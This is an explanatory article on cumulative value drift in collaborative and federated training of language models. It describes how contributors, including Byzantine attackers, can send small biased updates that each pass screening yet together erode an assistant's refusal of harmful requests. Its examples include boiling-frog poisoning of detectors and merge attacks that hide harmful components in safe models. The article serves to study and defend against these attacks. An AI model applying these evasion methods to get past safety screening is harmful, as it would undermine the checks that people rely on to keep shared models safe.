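# Cumulative value drift from individually acceptable updates in collaborative training

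## How does screening each update work in shared training?

In collaborative training, several contributors build one machine-learning model together. Each contributor uses its own data to work out a change to the model, called an update, and submits it to be merged with the others. The contributors may also agree on limits to how the finished model may behave. An obvious way to enforce these limits is per-update screening, which means testing each update before merging it and rejecting or altering any that fail. But the finished model is the sum of many small updates, sometimes from thousands of rounds, and testing each one alone doesn't test their combined effect.

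### Parameters, gradients and rounds

A neural network can be treated here as a long list of numbers called parameters, written θ, with billions of entries in a large language model. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a set of examples for a given θ, and training means changing θ so that the loss falls. The gradient of the loss is a list of the same length as θ that gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. To lower the loss, a training step multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from θ.

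When many parties hold the data, a central machine called a parameter server usually holds the model's parameters, θ. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes training in rounds. In each round, the server broadcasts the current θ, each contributor estimates a gradient from its own share of the data, and the server combines the estimates to update θ.

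Federated learning is the main case. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term at Google for training on people's phones, where the raw data never leaves the device and only the update travels. In its plainest form the server's step is

θᵗ⁺¹ = θᵗ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

where gₖ is contributor k's gradient, nₖ is the number of examples it holds and n is the total. This is a weighted average: a contributor with twice the data gets twice the say. In a variant called Federated Averaging, each contributor takes several steps on its own data first, and the server averages the resulting models. The update is then a difference between two sets of parameters, the ones that the contributor received and the ones it sent back. McMahan and colleagues wanted fewer rounds of communication, and got 10 to 100 times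 fewer. For anyone screening updates it also means that a single update can contain a good deal of learning.

The method is no longer limited to phones. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that three US nuclear-security laboratories (Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos) use it to train language models on classified machines, sharing weights but no data. In a separate project, four US supercomputers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry tasks in eight rounds. Other runs are open to volunteers. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model trained with 40 participants. *Agora* (Pluralis Research, 2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained over 40 days on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, that could join and leave at any time. The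 four supercomputer centres could review all 32 of their updates by hand, but an open run needs an automatic test.

### A value constraint is a region of acceptable models

A value constraint is a condition that the model must meet, written C(θ) ≤ 0, where θ is the model's parameters and C is a measurable quantity, such as the rate of a bad behaviour minus the highest rate the parties will tolerate. The parameter settings that meet the condition form a region, and training is supposed to end inside it.

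Each stakeholder has its own region of acceptable models, and a shared model has to lie in all of these regions at once. *Constrained Consensus and Optimization in Multi-Agent Networks* (2008) studies agents that optimise a joint objective "subject to the intersection of their local constraint sets". More recently, *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) gives each contributor i its own constraint gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0, such as a safety limit or a fairness mandate. A model θ satisfies all of these constraints exactly when the largest gᵢ(θ) is at or below zero.

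Constraining the largest gᵢ requires the model to satisfy every stakeholder's rule. Upadhyay, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization*, instead constrain the average, which is easier to satisfy. If one stakeholder's constraint value is −0.04 and another's is +0.02, the average is −0.01 and the model passes, even though it breaks the second stakeholder's rule. However, the stakeholders' acceptable regions may not overlap, in which case no model can satisfy the stricter form. Luo and colleagues assume that an acceptable model exists.

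Upadhyay and colleagues also point out that, in practice, the server cannot observe the true value of C and has to estimate it using a finite sample of data from the contributors taking part in that round. If the server makes a fresh estimate each round from a sample of fixed size, their guarantee keeps an error term that does not shrink, however long training runs.

### Filtering gradients through a value profile

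In June 2026 Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Value-Constrained Credit Assignment in Fully Delegated AI Cooperatives*, proposed a form of screening aimed squarely at values. An AI cooperative, in their sense, is a group whose members pool data and computing power to build a shared service, with an autonomous agent standing in for each member. Members differ in what they will allow. One might forbid military deployment, another might reject insurance risk scoring, and a third might require fairness across demographic groups. Each member hands its agent a value profile, vᵢ, along with its data. In every round the agent computes a gradient on the member's data and passes it through a filter Fᵢ:

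g̃ᵢ = Fᵢ(∇Lᵢ(θᵗ), vᵢ)

Here ∇Lᵢ(θᵗ) is the gradient of member i's loss at the current parameters, and g̃ᵢ is the admissible part of it. The cooperative then adds up what is left:

θᵗ⁺¹ = θᵗ − η Σᵢ g̃ᵢ

Apart from the filter, this differs from the federated step above only in being a plain sum, with no weighting by the amount of data. (Members also share revenue according to how much their admissible updates improve the model.) Yoon and colleagues leave the filter open and name four forms that it could take, each with a precedent:

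- Rules. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how to train a relatively harmless assistant from a short written list of principles, without human labels for harmful output.
- Projection. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, let the model take whatever step improves its performance and then move it to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. With several constraints they project onto each region in turn.
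- Gradient modification. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, remove from one gradient the part that points against another, and leave it alone if the two do not conflict. If the gradient to protect is (0, 1), a proposed (3, −1) becomes (3, 0).
- A learned classifier. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour and a model learns to predict their choices. A similar model could learn which updates a member would accept.

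Some of these precedents are easier to apply to updates than others. Projection and gradient surgery already work on parameters or gradients, but the written principles and the preference model judge behaviour, and nobody can tell from several billion numbers whether an update would make a model favour military use. To use them as filters, an agent would probably have to apply the update to a copy of the model and examine what the copy does. Even projection can let a step overshoot the constraint, though Yang and colleagues prove that the overshoot from an acceptable starting point is bounded and that the bound shrinks as the steps get smaller.

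In the two equations, the filter takes only the member's current gradient and its profile. It does not take the other members' gradients, the same member's earlier gradients, or the distance between the current model and the limit. Each profile also screens only its owner's gradient. A member that forbids military use can stop its own data from pushing the model toward that use, but the sum still includes everyone else's gradients.

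Yoon and colleagues presented a framework but ran no experiments. They expect "stabilization within a value-constrained feasible region" or some compromise between members, but they do not prove it. Their design uses traversal learning instead of federated averaging. Batbaatar and Yoon (2026) explain in *TL++* that this method assembles each training batch across the members' machines, so the gradient equals the one pooled data would give. This makes it easier to trace who contributed what, but it does not affect whether a sum of admissible gradients is itself admissible.

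### Robust aggregation

An older line of work screens updates because some contributors may be broken or hostile. A Byzantine contributor may send anything, and the standard analysis assumes it knows everyone else's updates and can collude with other Byzantine contributors. Blanchard and colleagues proved that just one can control the result of plain averaging. The attacker picks a target, scales it up to offset the averaging, and subtracts what the others sent, so the server's average equals the target. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Suppose that for one parameter five contributors send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 50. The mean is 10.86, far from what four of the five sent.

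The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately, here 1.1. As long as more than half of the contributors are honest, the median stays within the range of the honest values, whatever the others send. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows how accurate a model trained this way can be.

They did the same for the trimmed mean. For each parameter, this rule drops the same fixed fraction of values from the top and bottom and averages the rest. Dropping one value from each end of the example leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average about 1.13.

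Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, picks one whole update and discards the rest. With n contributors, of whom up to f may be Byzantine, it scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 closest neighbours, and keeps the update with the lowest score. In the example, with f = 1, that update is 1.0. The original proof needs 2f + 2 < n, so a group of ten can include at most three Byzantine contributors. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adapts Krum slightly and proves a guarantee for any f below half of n.

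All of these rules compare updates with one another, not with a value constraint. If most contributors' updates make an assistant slightly more likely to help with something dangerous, the median update will too. An attacker also doesn't have to send an extreme value like 50. Yin and colleagues point out that Byzantine contributors who send only moderate values are hard to detect and can still do significant damage.

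### Testing an update, a checkpoint or a trajectory

Real runs usually combine several kinds of screening. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) with contributors who could join over the internet without anyone's approval. A machine called the validator measures the model's loss on a small batch of text before and after applying an individual update. The difference is the main part of a score that decides whose updates count in that round. To save time, the validator measures the loss for only some contributors each round. It also checks whether an update helps more on the text assigned to that contributor than on other text, and gives a negative score if it does not, which discourages copying. Every contributor downloads the selected updates and merges them into its own copy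 of the model, without a central server. The system rescales the updates by their median size so that no single one dominates. By the late stages, the run had passed 110,000 training steps at 30 steps a round, or more than 3,600 rounds of screening. The validator tests updates for usefulness rather than values, but a value test could work the same way, with C in place of the loss.

That before-and-after comparison tests a single update by measuring the current model with one proposed change applied. A checkpoint check tests the merged model at a saved point in training. The method of Luo and colleagues does this at the start of every round. Contributors report how well the shared model meets each constraint, and if the estimated worst violation exceeds a tolerance, that round's training reduces the violation instead of the loss. Unlike a test of a single update, a checkpoint check measures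 the joint effect of everything merged so far, but a bad result does not identify the update responsible.

A trajectory check uses the record of the run. It might add up all the updates one contributor has sent since the start, or measure how far the model has moved from a fixed earlier version, called the reference model. Weak versions are already in use. The validator for Covenant-72B keeps a ranking of contributors that carries over from round to round, because a score from one small batch is noisy. Upadhyay and colleagues similarly blend each new estimate of the constraint C with previous ones. This averages out the noise, but the estimate lags behind as the model moves.

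### A running example

Suppose several organisations train a shared assistant to refuse harmful requests. They accept that it will sometimes fail, so they agree that it may wrongly comply with at most 5% of these requests. Let p(θ) be the true rate of wrongful compliance, so that the value constraint is C(θ) = p(θ) − 0.05 ≤ 0. At the start the rate is 2%, so C is −0.03 and the model is three percentage points below the limit.

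When an update arrives, the server applies it to a copy of the current model, tests the copy on 1,000 fresh harmful prompts and counts the failures. The limit corresponds to 50 failures. If the true failure rate is 2%, the count averages 20 but varies by chance. Its standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, so most repeats of the test would give between 11 and 29 failures.

The test almost always catches an update that raises the failure rate from 2% to 8%, because such an update produces about 80 failures. An update that raises the rate from 2% to 2.1% produces 21 failures on average, which the test can't distinguish from the 20 expected if nothing had changed. That update passes, and a run of several thousand rounds can include a great many like it.

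## How can updates that each pass add up to a model that fails?

Screening works under ideal conditions. Suppose the starting model θ⁰ satisfies C(θ⁰) ≤ 0. In each round, the server forms the merged model, measures C on it exactly, and adopts it only if C ≤ 0. Otherwise it keeps the old model. By induction, every model is then acceptable, because the first one is and each later one either is the same as its predecessor or has passed the test itself. This holds for any number of rounds, even if some contributors are malicious, and the server needs no record of past rounds. Contributors can still push the model up to the limit, C = 0, but not beyond it.

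Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, built a method on this logic. They start from a model that meets a specification and compute a box around it in parameter space, with a lowest and a highest value for each parameter. To certify the box, they pass these ranges through the network in place of single numbers, which gives a worst-case score for all the models inside. Any training method may then propose any update, and a projection step moves each parameter that has left its range back to the nearest end. With several constraints, each gets its own box and the model has to stay where they overlap. However, the worst-case scores become more pessimistic as networks get deeper and wider, and the early layers of a deep network may get ranges so narrow that they can hardly change. The experiments covered image classification, hate-speech detection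 and sentiment analysis, so they don't show that the method can certify how an assistant behaves in conversation.

The induction holds only if the filter measures the right quantity exactly, on the merged model. Real filters depart from this in five ways. They test the change instead of the resulting model, test contributions separately instead of together, measure with noise, use a linear approximation of C, or measure a proxy for C. A single filter can do several of these.

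### Testing the change instead of the model

A rule that no update may raise the assistant's failure rate by more than 0.1 percentage points doesn't limit the final model's failure rate. If the rate starts at 2% and must not exceed 5%, thirty updates that each add 0.1 points bring it to 5%, and a thirty-first exceeds the limit even though the rule allows it.

Drug regulation has the same problem, known as bio-creep. Some trials aim to show only that a new drug is not much worse than the current standard. If each approved drug becomes the standard for the next trial, quality can slip a little every time. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this for diagnostic software. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one of sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity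 (the share of healthy people it clears), and worsened neither by more than 5 points. The simulated manufacturer kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse.

When the approval test compared each proposal with the last approved version, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9% over an average of only about nine approved updates. When it compared proposals with the original model instead, sensitivity ended at 77.9%.

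A fixed comparison also has a drawback. In a second simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed models first improved and then alternated between decline and recovery. Most of the declines passed the test against the original model, because even a much worse version still beat the original. Sensitivity ended at 74.9%, against 80.1% with the moving comparison. This matters less for a value constraint with a fixed limit. If an assistant's failure rate improves to 1% and then rises to 4%, it is still within the 5% limit that the parties agreed.

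### Testing contributions one at a time

The cooperative that Yoon and colleagues propose credits each agent's update with the improvement that would follow "if only agent i's admissible update were applied". A value test that also measured each update alone would miss joint effects. Suppose the assistant starts with a failure rate of 2%, the limit is 5%, and ten contributors each send an update that adds 0.4 points. Tested on separate copies of the assistant, each update gives a failure rate of 2.4%, well under the limit. The server then sums the updates, and the merged model's failure rate is 6%. Each update was tested against the full three points of headroom, although all ten have to share those three points in the merged model.

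In that example the effects simply add up. Other effects exist only in combination. Let x measure how readily the assistant believes users who claim to be professionals, and let y measure how much dangerous technical detail it gives to people it takes for professionals. Both start at 0, and the failure rate is

p = 0.02 + 0.04xy

One contributor's update sets x to 1. The assistant then accepts claims of professional status but gives professionals nothing extra, so the rate stays at 2%. Another contributor's update sets y to 1. Alone, this also leaves the rate at 2%, because the assistant doesn't accept anyone's claim to the status. With both updates merged, anyone who claims to be a chemist gets the details, and the rate rises to 6%. Even an exact test of each update alone would have found no harm.

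Averaging the updates instead of summing them would give x = y = 0.5 and a rate of 3%, which is acceptable. Averaging is safe in general if the acceptable region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. An average of acceptable models then lies inside the region. Convexity can't be assumed for a neural network, however. If the 0.04 in the formula were 0.16, each update alone would still be harmless, but the averaged model would have a rate of 6%.

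Updates that each pass seem more likely to add up to a model that fails when someone designs them to. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes an attack that hides components in language models that are each safe on their own. Once merged, the models gave harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports on ordinary merges of five task-specific models, and compliance with plainly harmful requests stayed near zero in all ten pairings. But ten merges of two models each are a small sample compared with thousands of training rounds with dozens of contributors. A survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), lists merging adapters (small sets of add-on parameters) as one way to invalidate the safety assumptions under which each part was evaluated.

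One remedy is to keep conflicting changes out of the same round. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) mentions an older optimisation method, MGM, in which neighbouring agents compare how much each would gain from a move and never make conflicting moves at the same time. In a shared neural network, almost every update touches the same parameters, so this would probably mean merging one update per round and losing most of the benefit of training in parallel. Testing the merged model would slow training less.

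### Measuring with noise

In the running example, the 1,000-prompt test has a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points at the starting failure rate. If each update adds 0.05 points to that rate, about a ninth of the standard error, then 60 updates add 60 × 0.05 = 3 points and bring the assistant to the 5% limit, and the 61st puts it over.

A bigger test is of limited help. The server would need more than 600,000 separate prompts for each version before a difference of 0.05 percentage points between them equaled two standard errors. Running both versions on the same prompts would remove much of the noise, but such an update would still cause only one extra failure per 2,000 prompts.

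The server can instead ignore the change from each update and reject any copy that fails on more than 50 of the 1,000 prompts. Near the start, almost every submission passes, but when the true failure rate reaches 5%, about half are rejected. This is a noisy version of the test in the induction. It slows the drift but doesn't stop it at the limit, because a contributor can resubmit a rejected update and have it tested on a new sample of prompts. If updates arrive one at a time, each accepted update adds 0.05 percentage points, and nothing counteracts the drift, the true failure rate takes about 90 submissions to rise from 5% to 6% and about 1,000 more to reach 7%. A run like Covenant-72B's, with over 3,600 rounds, is long enough for both increases.

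The usual answer is a safety margin. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a standard inequality for scores between 0 and 1: the measured rate must be below the limit by at least √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), where N is the number of test examples and β is the acceptable chance of error. With 1,000 prompts and β = 5%, the margin is 3.9 points, so the assistant would have to measure 1.1% or less. The starting model, at 2%, would usually fail. With 10,000 prompts the margin falls to 1.2 points, but that covers a single test. To keep the total chance of error at 5% over 3,600 tests, the margin has to be about 2.4 points. (Sharper inequalities exist for rare events and ask for less.)

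The more updates are tested, the more likely it is that a bad one will pass by luck. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that these errors can accumulate until the tests no longer protect against gradual decline. The statistical corrections for repeated testing assume that the data always come from the same distribution, which may not be true in a long training run where contributors and users change.

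### Random changes and aligned changes

Sixty updates were enough to reach the limit only because they all moved the failure rate in the same direction. If each update independently raised or lowered the rate by 0.05 points with equal probability, most of the changes would cancel. The variances of independent changes add, so the typical total after N updates grows with √N. After 60 updates, it would be 0.05 × √60, or about 0.4 points. A typical total of 3 points would take 60², or 3,600, updates.

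Real updates probably combine random and consistent changes. Suppose each has a random part of 0.05 points, up or down, and a constant upward part of 0.01. After N updates, the constant part adds up to 0.01N and the random part typically to about 0.05√N, so the two are equal after 25 updates. After 300, the constant part has used up all three points of headroom, while the random part typically amounts to less than one.

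A small bias repeated in the same direction over many rounds is called a time-coupled perturbation, and aggregation rules that evaluate each round separately cannot fully remove it. Such a bias can arise without an attacker: if all the contributors reward the assistant for being helpful and few of them have harmful requests in their data, their honest updates could easily be biased towards compliance.

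### Linear approximations and proxies

Some filters estimate an update's effect from gradients instead of running the updated model. They approximate the change in C from a parameter change Δθ as ∇C(θ)·Δθ, which treats C as linear. The true change also includes a curvature term, ½ΔθᵀHΔθ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of C. An update with a predicted effect of zero can still raise C through this term, and many such updates can raise it a lot. Halving the step size quarters the curvature term for each step, but covering the same distance takes twice as many steps, so the total error halves.

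*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained language models on 100 harmless examples, chosen by how strongly their gradients conflicted with safety. In one model that had complied with none of the harmful test requests beforehand, avoiding the highly conflicting examples lowered compliance after fine-tuning from 83% to 54%. Across all the models, compliance was above 52% even with the least conflicting examples. Gradient direction therefore predicted some of the damage, but a filter that admitted only the least conflicting examples would still have let through a model that complied with more than half of the harmful test requests.

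A proxy can fail even when it is measured precisely. A common way to protect an assistant's refusals is to remove toxic text from the training data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that some harmless-looking examples also erode safety, and toxicity detectors pass them because they contain nothing toxic. A limit on the size of each update is also a proxy that can fail, because a small change in the parameters may have a large effect on one narrow behaviour. A fixed list of test prompts can fail too, if contributors can learn what is on it.

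Proxies are still useful as long as the final check doesn't rely on them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues computed their boxes using a smooth substitute for accuracy, because their method needs a quantity with a gradient, but they based the final certificate on true accuracy. Collaborative training could do the same, checking each update with a proxy that takes little compute and running the real test on the merged model.

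### Detectors that retrain on what they accept

Cumulative drift was a problem in computer security well before anyone trained language models collaboratively. An anomaly detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags deviations. Because normal traffic changes over time, many detectors keep retraining on recent data. Each item that passes then shifts the standard for the next one, so an attacker can move the standard step by step.

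*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker can weaken a detector by adding junk traffic to the data it learns from. The experiment used data from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 main nodes. The detector summarised each week's traffic by its four main patterns of variation and flagged traffic that fitted them badly. A simulated attacker sent junk traffic along one route the week before flooding it, so that the detector would learn to treat large swings there as normal. Trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. When the junk added 10% to the route's traffic during the training week, it missed 24%.

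The slower version, which they called Boiling Frog, spread the preparation over several weeks. Traffic rose by 5% a week for three weeks, about 16% in total, and the attacker then had a 50% chance of evading detection. Giving the detector more patterns to work with did not solve the problem. Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, used the same metaphor for attacks on systems that estimate delays between computers. But Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can’t Boil This Frog*, found that neural-network detectors for industrial control systems were more robust to this kind of poisoning than detectors in other fields.

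Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out exactly how far an attacker can get against a very simple detector. It keeps a centre c, the average of n data points, and accepts a new point x if it lies within a distance r of c. After each accepted point, the centre moves:

c′ = c + (x − c)/n

The attacker does best by placing every point on the edge of the accepted ball, in the direction of the target. Each point passes and moves the centre by r/n, where r is the ball's radius, so after i points the centre has moved i/n radii. If n is 1,000, it takes 3,000 points to move the centre by three radii. There is no limit to how far the centre can move, even though every point was acceptable when it arrived.

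Progress is slower if the detector never discards old points, because each new point then has less weight than the one before. The displacement is at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so moving three radii takes about 19,000 points. But a detector that keeps every point also becomes slow to follow legitimate changes, and following them was the reason for retraining it.

Both results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a fixed share ν, the displacement levels off. The remaining points come from honest users and are centred on the original position. Once the centre has moved by D radii, each honest point pulls it back by D/n on average, while each of the attacker's points still pushes it forward by 1/n. The expected change per point is therefore

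(ν − (1 − ν)D)/n

which is zero when D = ν/(1 − ν). However long the attack lasts, the expected displacement never exceeds that. An attacker with 5% of the data can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, and one with half of it by one radius. The bound is a pure number, so the distance it allows depends on r. An operator who doubles the radius to get fewer false alarms also doubles how far the attacker can move the centre.

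Kloft and Laskov checked the bound on real web traffic. For 20 kinds of attack, the target lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii beyond the edge of the ball, so by the formula the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. They simulated the hardest attack, the one requiring 15.2%, and it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. The derivation assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest points even after the centre has moved. To keep that roughly true, they added a check that stops the detector from learning and reloads a safe earlier state if it starts rejecting too much honest traffic.

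Displacement is limited because the honest data pull the centre back harder the further it moves. Whether anything similar happens in collaborative training depends on what the honest contributors are training for. Suppose an attacker adds 0.05 points to the assistant's failure rate every round, and the other contributors' data include enough examples of good refusals to remove 2% of the excess over the original rate each round. The excess then levels off at 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 points, and the failure rate at 4.5%. If the other contributors' data remove only 1% of the excess each round, they level off at 5 points and 7%. If those data don't affect refusals at all, the drift grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

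## Why does judging one round at a time leave room for drift?

A server that judges one round at a time usually can't detect a push of 0.05 points in the same direction every round, because honest contributors' updates already differ from one another by much more than that. The server has to accept updates that vary this much, so it can also accept updates with a small bias.

### Honest updates need room to vary

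Honest contributors send different updates partly because each one estimates its gradient from a small random batch of examples. Even two contributors with the same data will disagree, and either would send a different update if the server asked again. Let σ be the standard deviation of this noise around the true gradient. Differences in the contributors' data (heterogeneity) add lasting disagreement, but noise alone is enough to hide a bias.

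Honest updates vary, so a server that screens them has to accept a range around the true gradient, called its tolerance band. Suppose the noise in a single parameter follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the server rejects every update more than 3σ from the true gradient, it rejects about one honest update in 370. To catch a shift of 0.5σ in a single round, it would have to lower the cutoff to about 0.5σ, and it would then reject 62% of honest updates. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, give this natural diversity as the reason benign updates are hard to tell from malicious ones. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg showed that small shifts inside the band defeated the defences of the time.

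A real update has millions of parameters, which widens the band in any one direction. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that in high dimensions nobody can identify the outliers one by one, even when together they move the mean a long way. Suppose an update has a million parameters, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. An honest update then lies about 1,000 from the true gradient, give or take 0.7. A shift of 10 along one direction raises the typical distance by only 0.05. A screen based on distance would miss it, although the shift is ten times the noise in that direction. This matters for a value constraint if the constrained behaviour depends mainly on a few directions.

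The server can narrow the band by requesting larger batches. Quadrupling the batch size halves σ but takes four times as much computation, and it doesn't reduce heterogeneity.

### What a single round can hide

Even the best aggregation rule can't guarantee that it will remove all Byzantine influence within one round. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule by its robustness coefficient, which is the worst-case squared distance between the rule's output and the honest contributors' mean, divided by the honest contributors' variance. With n contributors, of whom f may be Byzantine, no rule has a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). For five Byzantine contributors out of 25, that bound is 1/3.

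A small example shows where the number comes from. Suppose 20 contributors send 0 and five send 1. If the 20 are honest, they agree perfectly, and the rule should return 0. But the five that sent 1 might be honest, along with 15 of the others, while five Byzantine contributors sent 0. The server receives the same 25 numbers in both cases, so the rule would return 0 again. The honest mean would now be 0.25 and the honest variance 0.1875, so the squared error would be 0.0625, a third of that variance. Particular rules can do worse than this minimum. Bareilles and colleagues prove that the coefficient for Krum is at least 1.5 here.

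Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give a similar limit for random updates. Let δ be the largest share of contributors that may be Byzantine, and let ρ² be an upper bound on the expected squared distance between two honest updates. (If honest updates have independent noise with variance σ², that distance is 2σ².) In some cases, every rule that combines one round's updates has an expected squared error of at least order δρ². The theorem states the minimum as δρ², while the proof in the appendix supports δρ²/4. Recruiting more contributors reduces ordinary noise in an average, but it doesn't lower this minimum if the Byzantine share stays the same.

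In the proof, Byzantine contributors imitate honest ones. With δ = 0.2 and ρ² = 2, suppose each honest contributor sends 0 with a probability of 90% and 3.16 with a probability of 10%, so the true mean is 0.316. In a second case, every honest contributor always sends 0, and the Byzantine contributors send 3.16 as often as it would have appeared in the first case. With 25 contributors, five of them Byzantine, they can do this exactly in the 97% of rounds that need no more than five such values. In those rounds the server receives the same numbers in both cases, although the right answer is 0.316 in the first and 0 in the second. The squared difference between the two answers is 0.1, or δρ²/4.

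### Twenty-five contributors over many rounds

An error of this kind builds up if it points the same way every round. Suppose 25 contributors train a model with a single parameter x, and the true loss is μx²/2, where μ = 0.1 measures how strongly the honest data pull the model back toward the best value, x = 0. The true gradient is then 0.1x. Every contributor's gradient has noise of σ = 1, and five contributors also subtract 0.5 from theirs.

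The five shifts change the average of the 25 updates by 5 × 0.5/25 = 0.1, so the server follows 0.1x − 0.1 on average instead of 0.1x. Since 0.1x − 0.1 is zero at x = 1, the model settles around 1 instead of 0.

Rejecting updates more than 3σ from the true gradient doesn't help, even if the server has that gradient, because a shift of 0.5σ is far inside the cutoff. Noise pushes an honest contributor's updates past the cutoff in about 0.27% of rounds and a shifted contributor's in about 0.64%. Over 3,600 rounds, that means roughly 10 rejections for the honest contributor and 23 for the shifted one. Counting each contributor's rejections might reveal the difference, but a server that judges each round separately detects only occasional outliers.

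Replacing the average with the median hardly helps either, because the shifted contributors' values overlap so much with the honest ones that the median moves by about 0.098, almost as far as the average. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bias in the average moves the model by 0.01 in the first round, while noise typically moves it by 0.02 in either direction. But after 100 rounds the model is on average 63% of the way to 1, and after 500 rounds more than 99%. It then fluctuates around 1 because of noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. A smaller learning rate would reduce the fluctuations, but they would still be centred on 1.

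Suppose the shared assistant's failure rate is 2% at x = 0 and rises by four percentage points for each unit of x. Along the average path, the failure rate then crosses the 5% limit after about 140 rounds and levels off at 6%. The final distance is the bias divided by μ, so with μ = 0.01 the model would settle at x = 10.

### A limit for every method that ignores who sent what

The example used the average and the median, but Karimireddy and colleagues prove a limit for a much larger class, which they call permutation-invariant methods. A method is permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when the contributors' names are shuffled separately in each round. Any method that uses only the current round's updates has this property, including the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Krum. So does a method that stores every update from the whole run but not the senders' names.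 None of these methods can link one contributor's updates across rounds.

The theorem concerns training with n contributors, at least (1 − δ)n of them honest. It makes these assumptions:

- The loss f is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate, and it has a lower bound.
- Each honest contributor's gradient is correct on average, with independent noise of variance at most σ².
- The Byzantine contributors know everything the honest ones compute, and they are the same contributors throughout the run.
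- The number of possible Byzantine contributors, δn, is at least 4(1 + log t), where t is the number of rounds.

Under these conditions, for every permutation-invariant method there is a μ-strongly convex loss on which the method does badly. (Strongly convex means that the loss curves upwards at least as steeply as μx²/2.) If x̃ₜ is the method's output after t rounds and x* is the best model, then

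E[f(x̃ₜ)] − f(x*) ≥ c · δσ²/μ

where E is the expected value and c is a positive constant. The error doesn't shrink as training continues, and it grows as μ gets smaller.

The proof extends the imitation trick to a whole run. Karimireddy and colleagues set up two training problems. In the all-honest problem, each gradient is usually μx, but with probability δ/6 it is μx − σ/√(δ/6). These rare gradients move the best model to x = σ√(δ/6)/μ. In the imitation problem, every honest gradient is μx, so the best model is x = 0, and Byzantine contributors supply the same number of rare gradients each round as in the all-honest problem. They fail only if some round needs more than δn rare gradients, and the condition on δn keeps the probability of this happening in any of the t rounds below one half. So at least half the time, the server receives the same updates in both problems, apart from who sent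 them, and a permutation-invariant method must give the same answer to both.

In the example (δ = 0.2, σ = 1, μ = 0.1), one in 30 gradients is of the rare kind, and the best models for the two problems are 1.83 apart. A method that stops halfway between them is off by about 0.9 on both problems. Karimireddy and colleagues take μ times the squared distance between the two best models as the scale of the error, which gives δσ²/6μ, or 0.33 here.

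With 25 contributors and δ = 0.2, the condition on the number of contributors holds only for a single round. A run of 3,600 rounds, about as long as Covenant-72B's, would need 184 contributors. But the condition is stricter than the proof requires. For 25 contributors, a direct calculation gives a probability of about 60% that none of the 3,600 rounds calls for more than five rare gradients, and the proof needs only 50%.

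Anyone tracking who sent each gradient could soon tell the two problems apart. After 20 rounds, about 12 different contributors would have sent a rare gradient in the all-honest problem, but at most five in the imitation problem. Defences such as momentum and cumulative sums use this kind of information, but it helps only if the Byzantine contributors keep the same identities. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if a different group may be Byzantine in each round, the limit applies to every algorithm, even one that uses information from earlier rounds. They suggest registering all participants in advance, which conflicts with runs designed to let anyone join without approval.

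Karimireddy and colleagues describe the outcome as divergence, but for a fixed μ the theorem proves only that an error never goes away. It also proves only that, for each method, there is some problem on which it fails this way. Malinovsky and colleagues likewise treat the result as a reason to use information from earlier rounds, not as proof that every memoryless algorithm fails on every problem. The theorem is about the loss rather than a value constraint, so it implies a broken constraint only if the constraint's limit is closer to the best model than the farthest point the drift can reach.

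### Why the worst case is larger than the example

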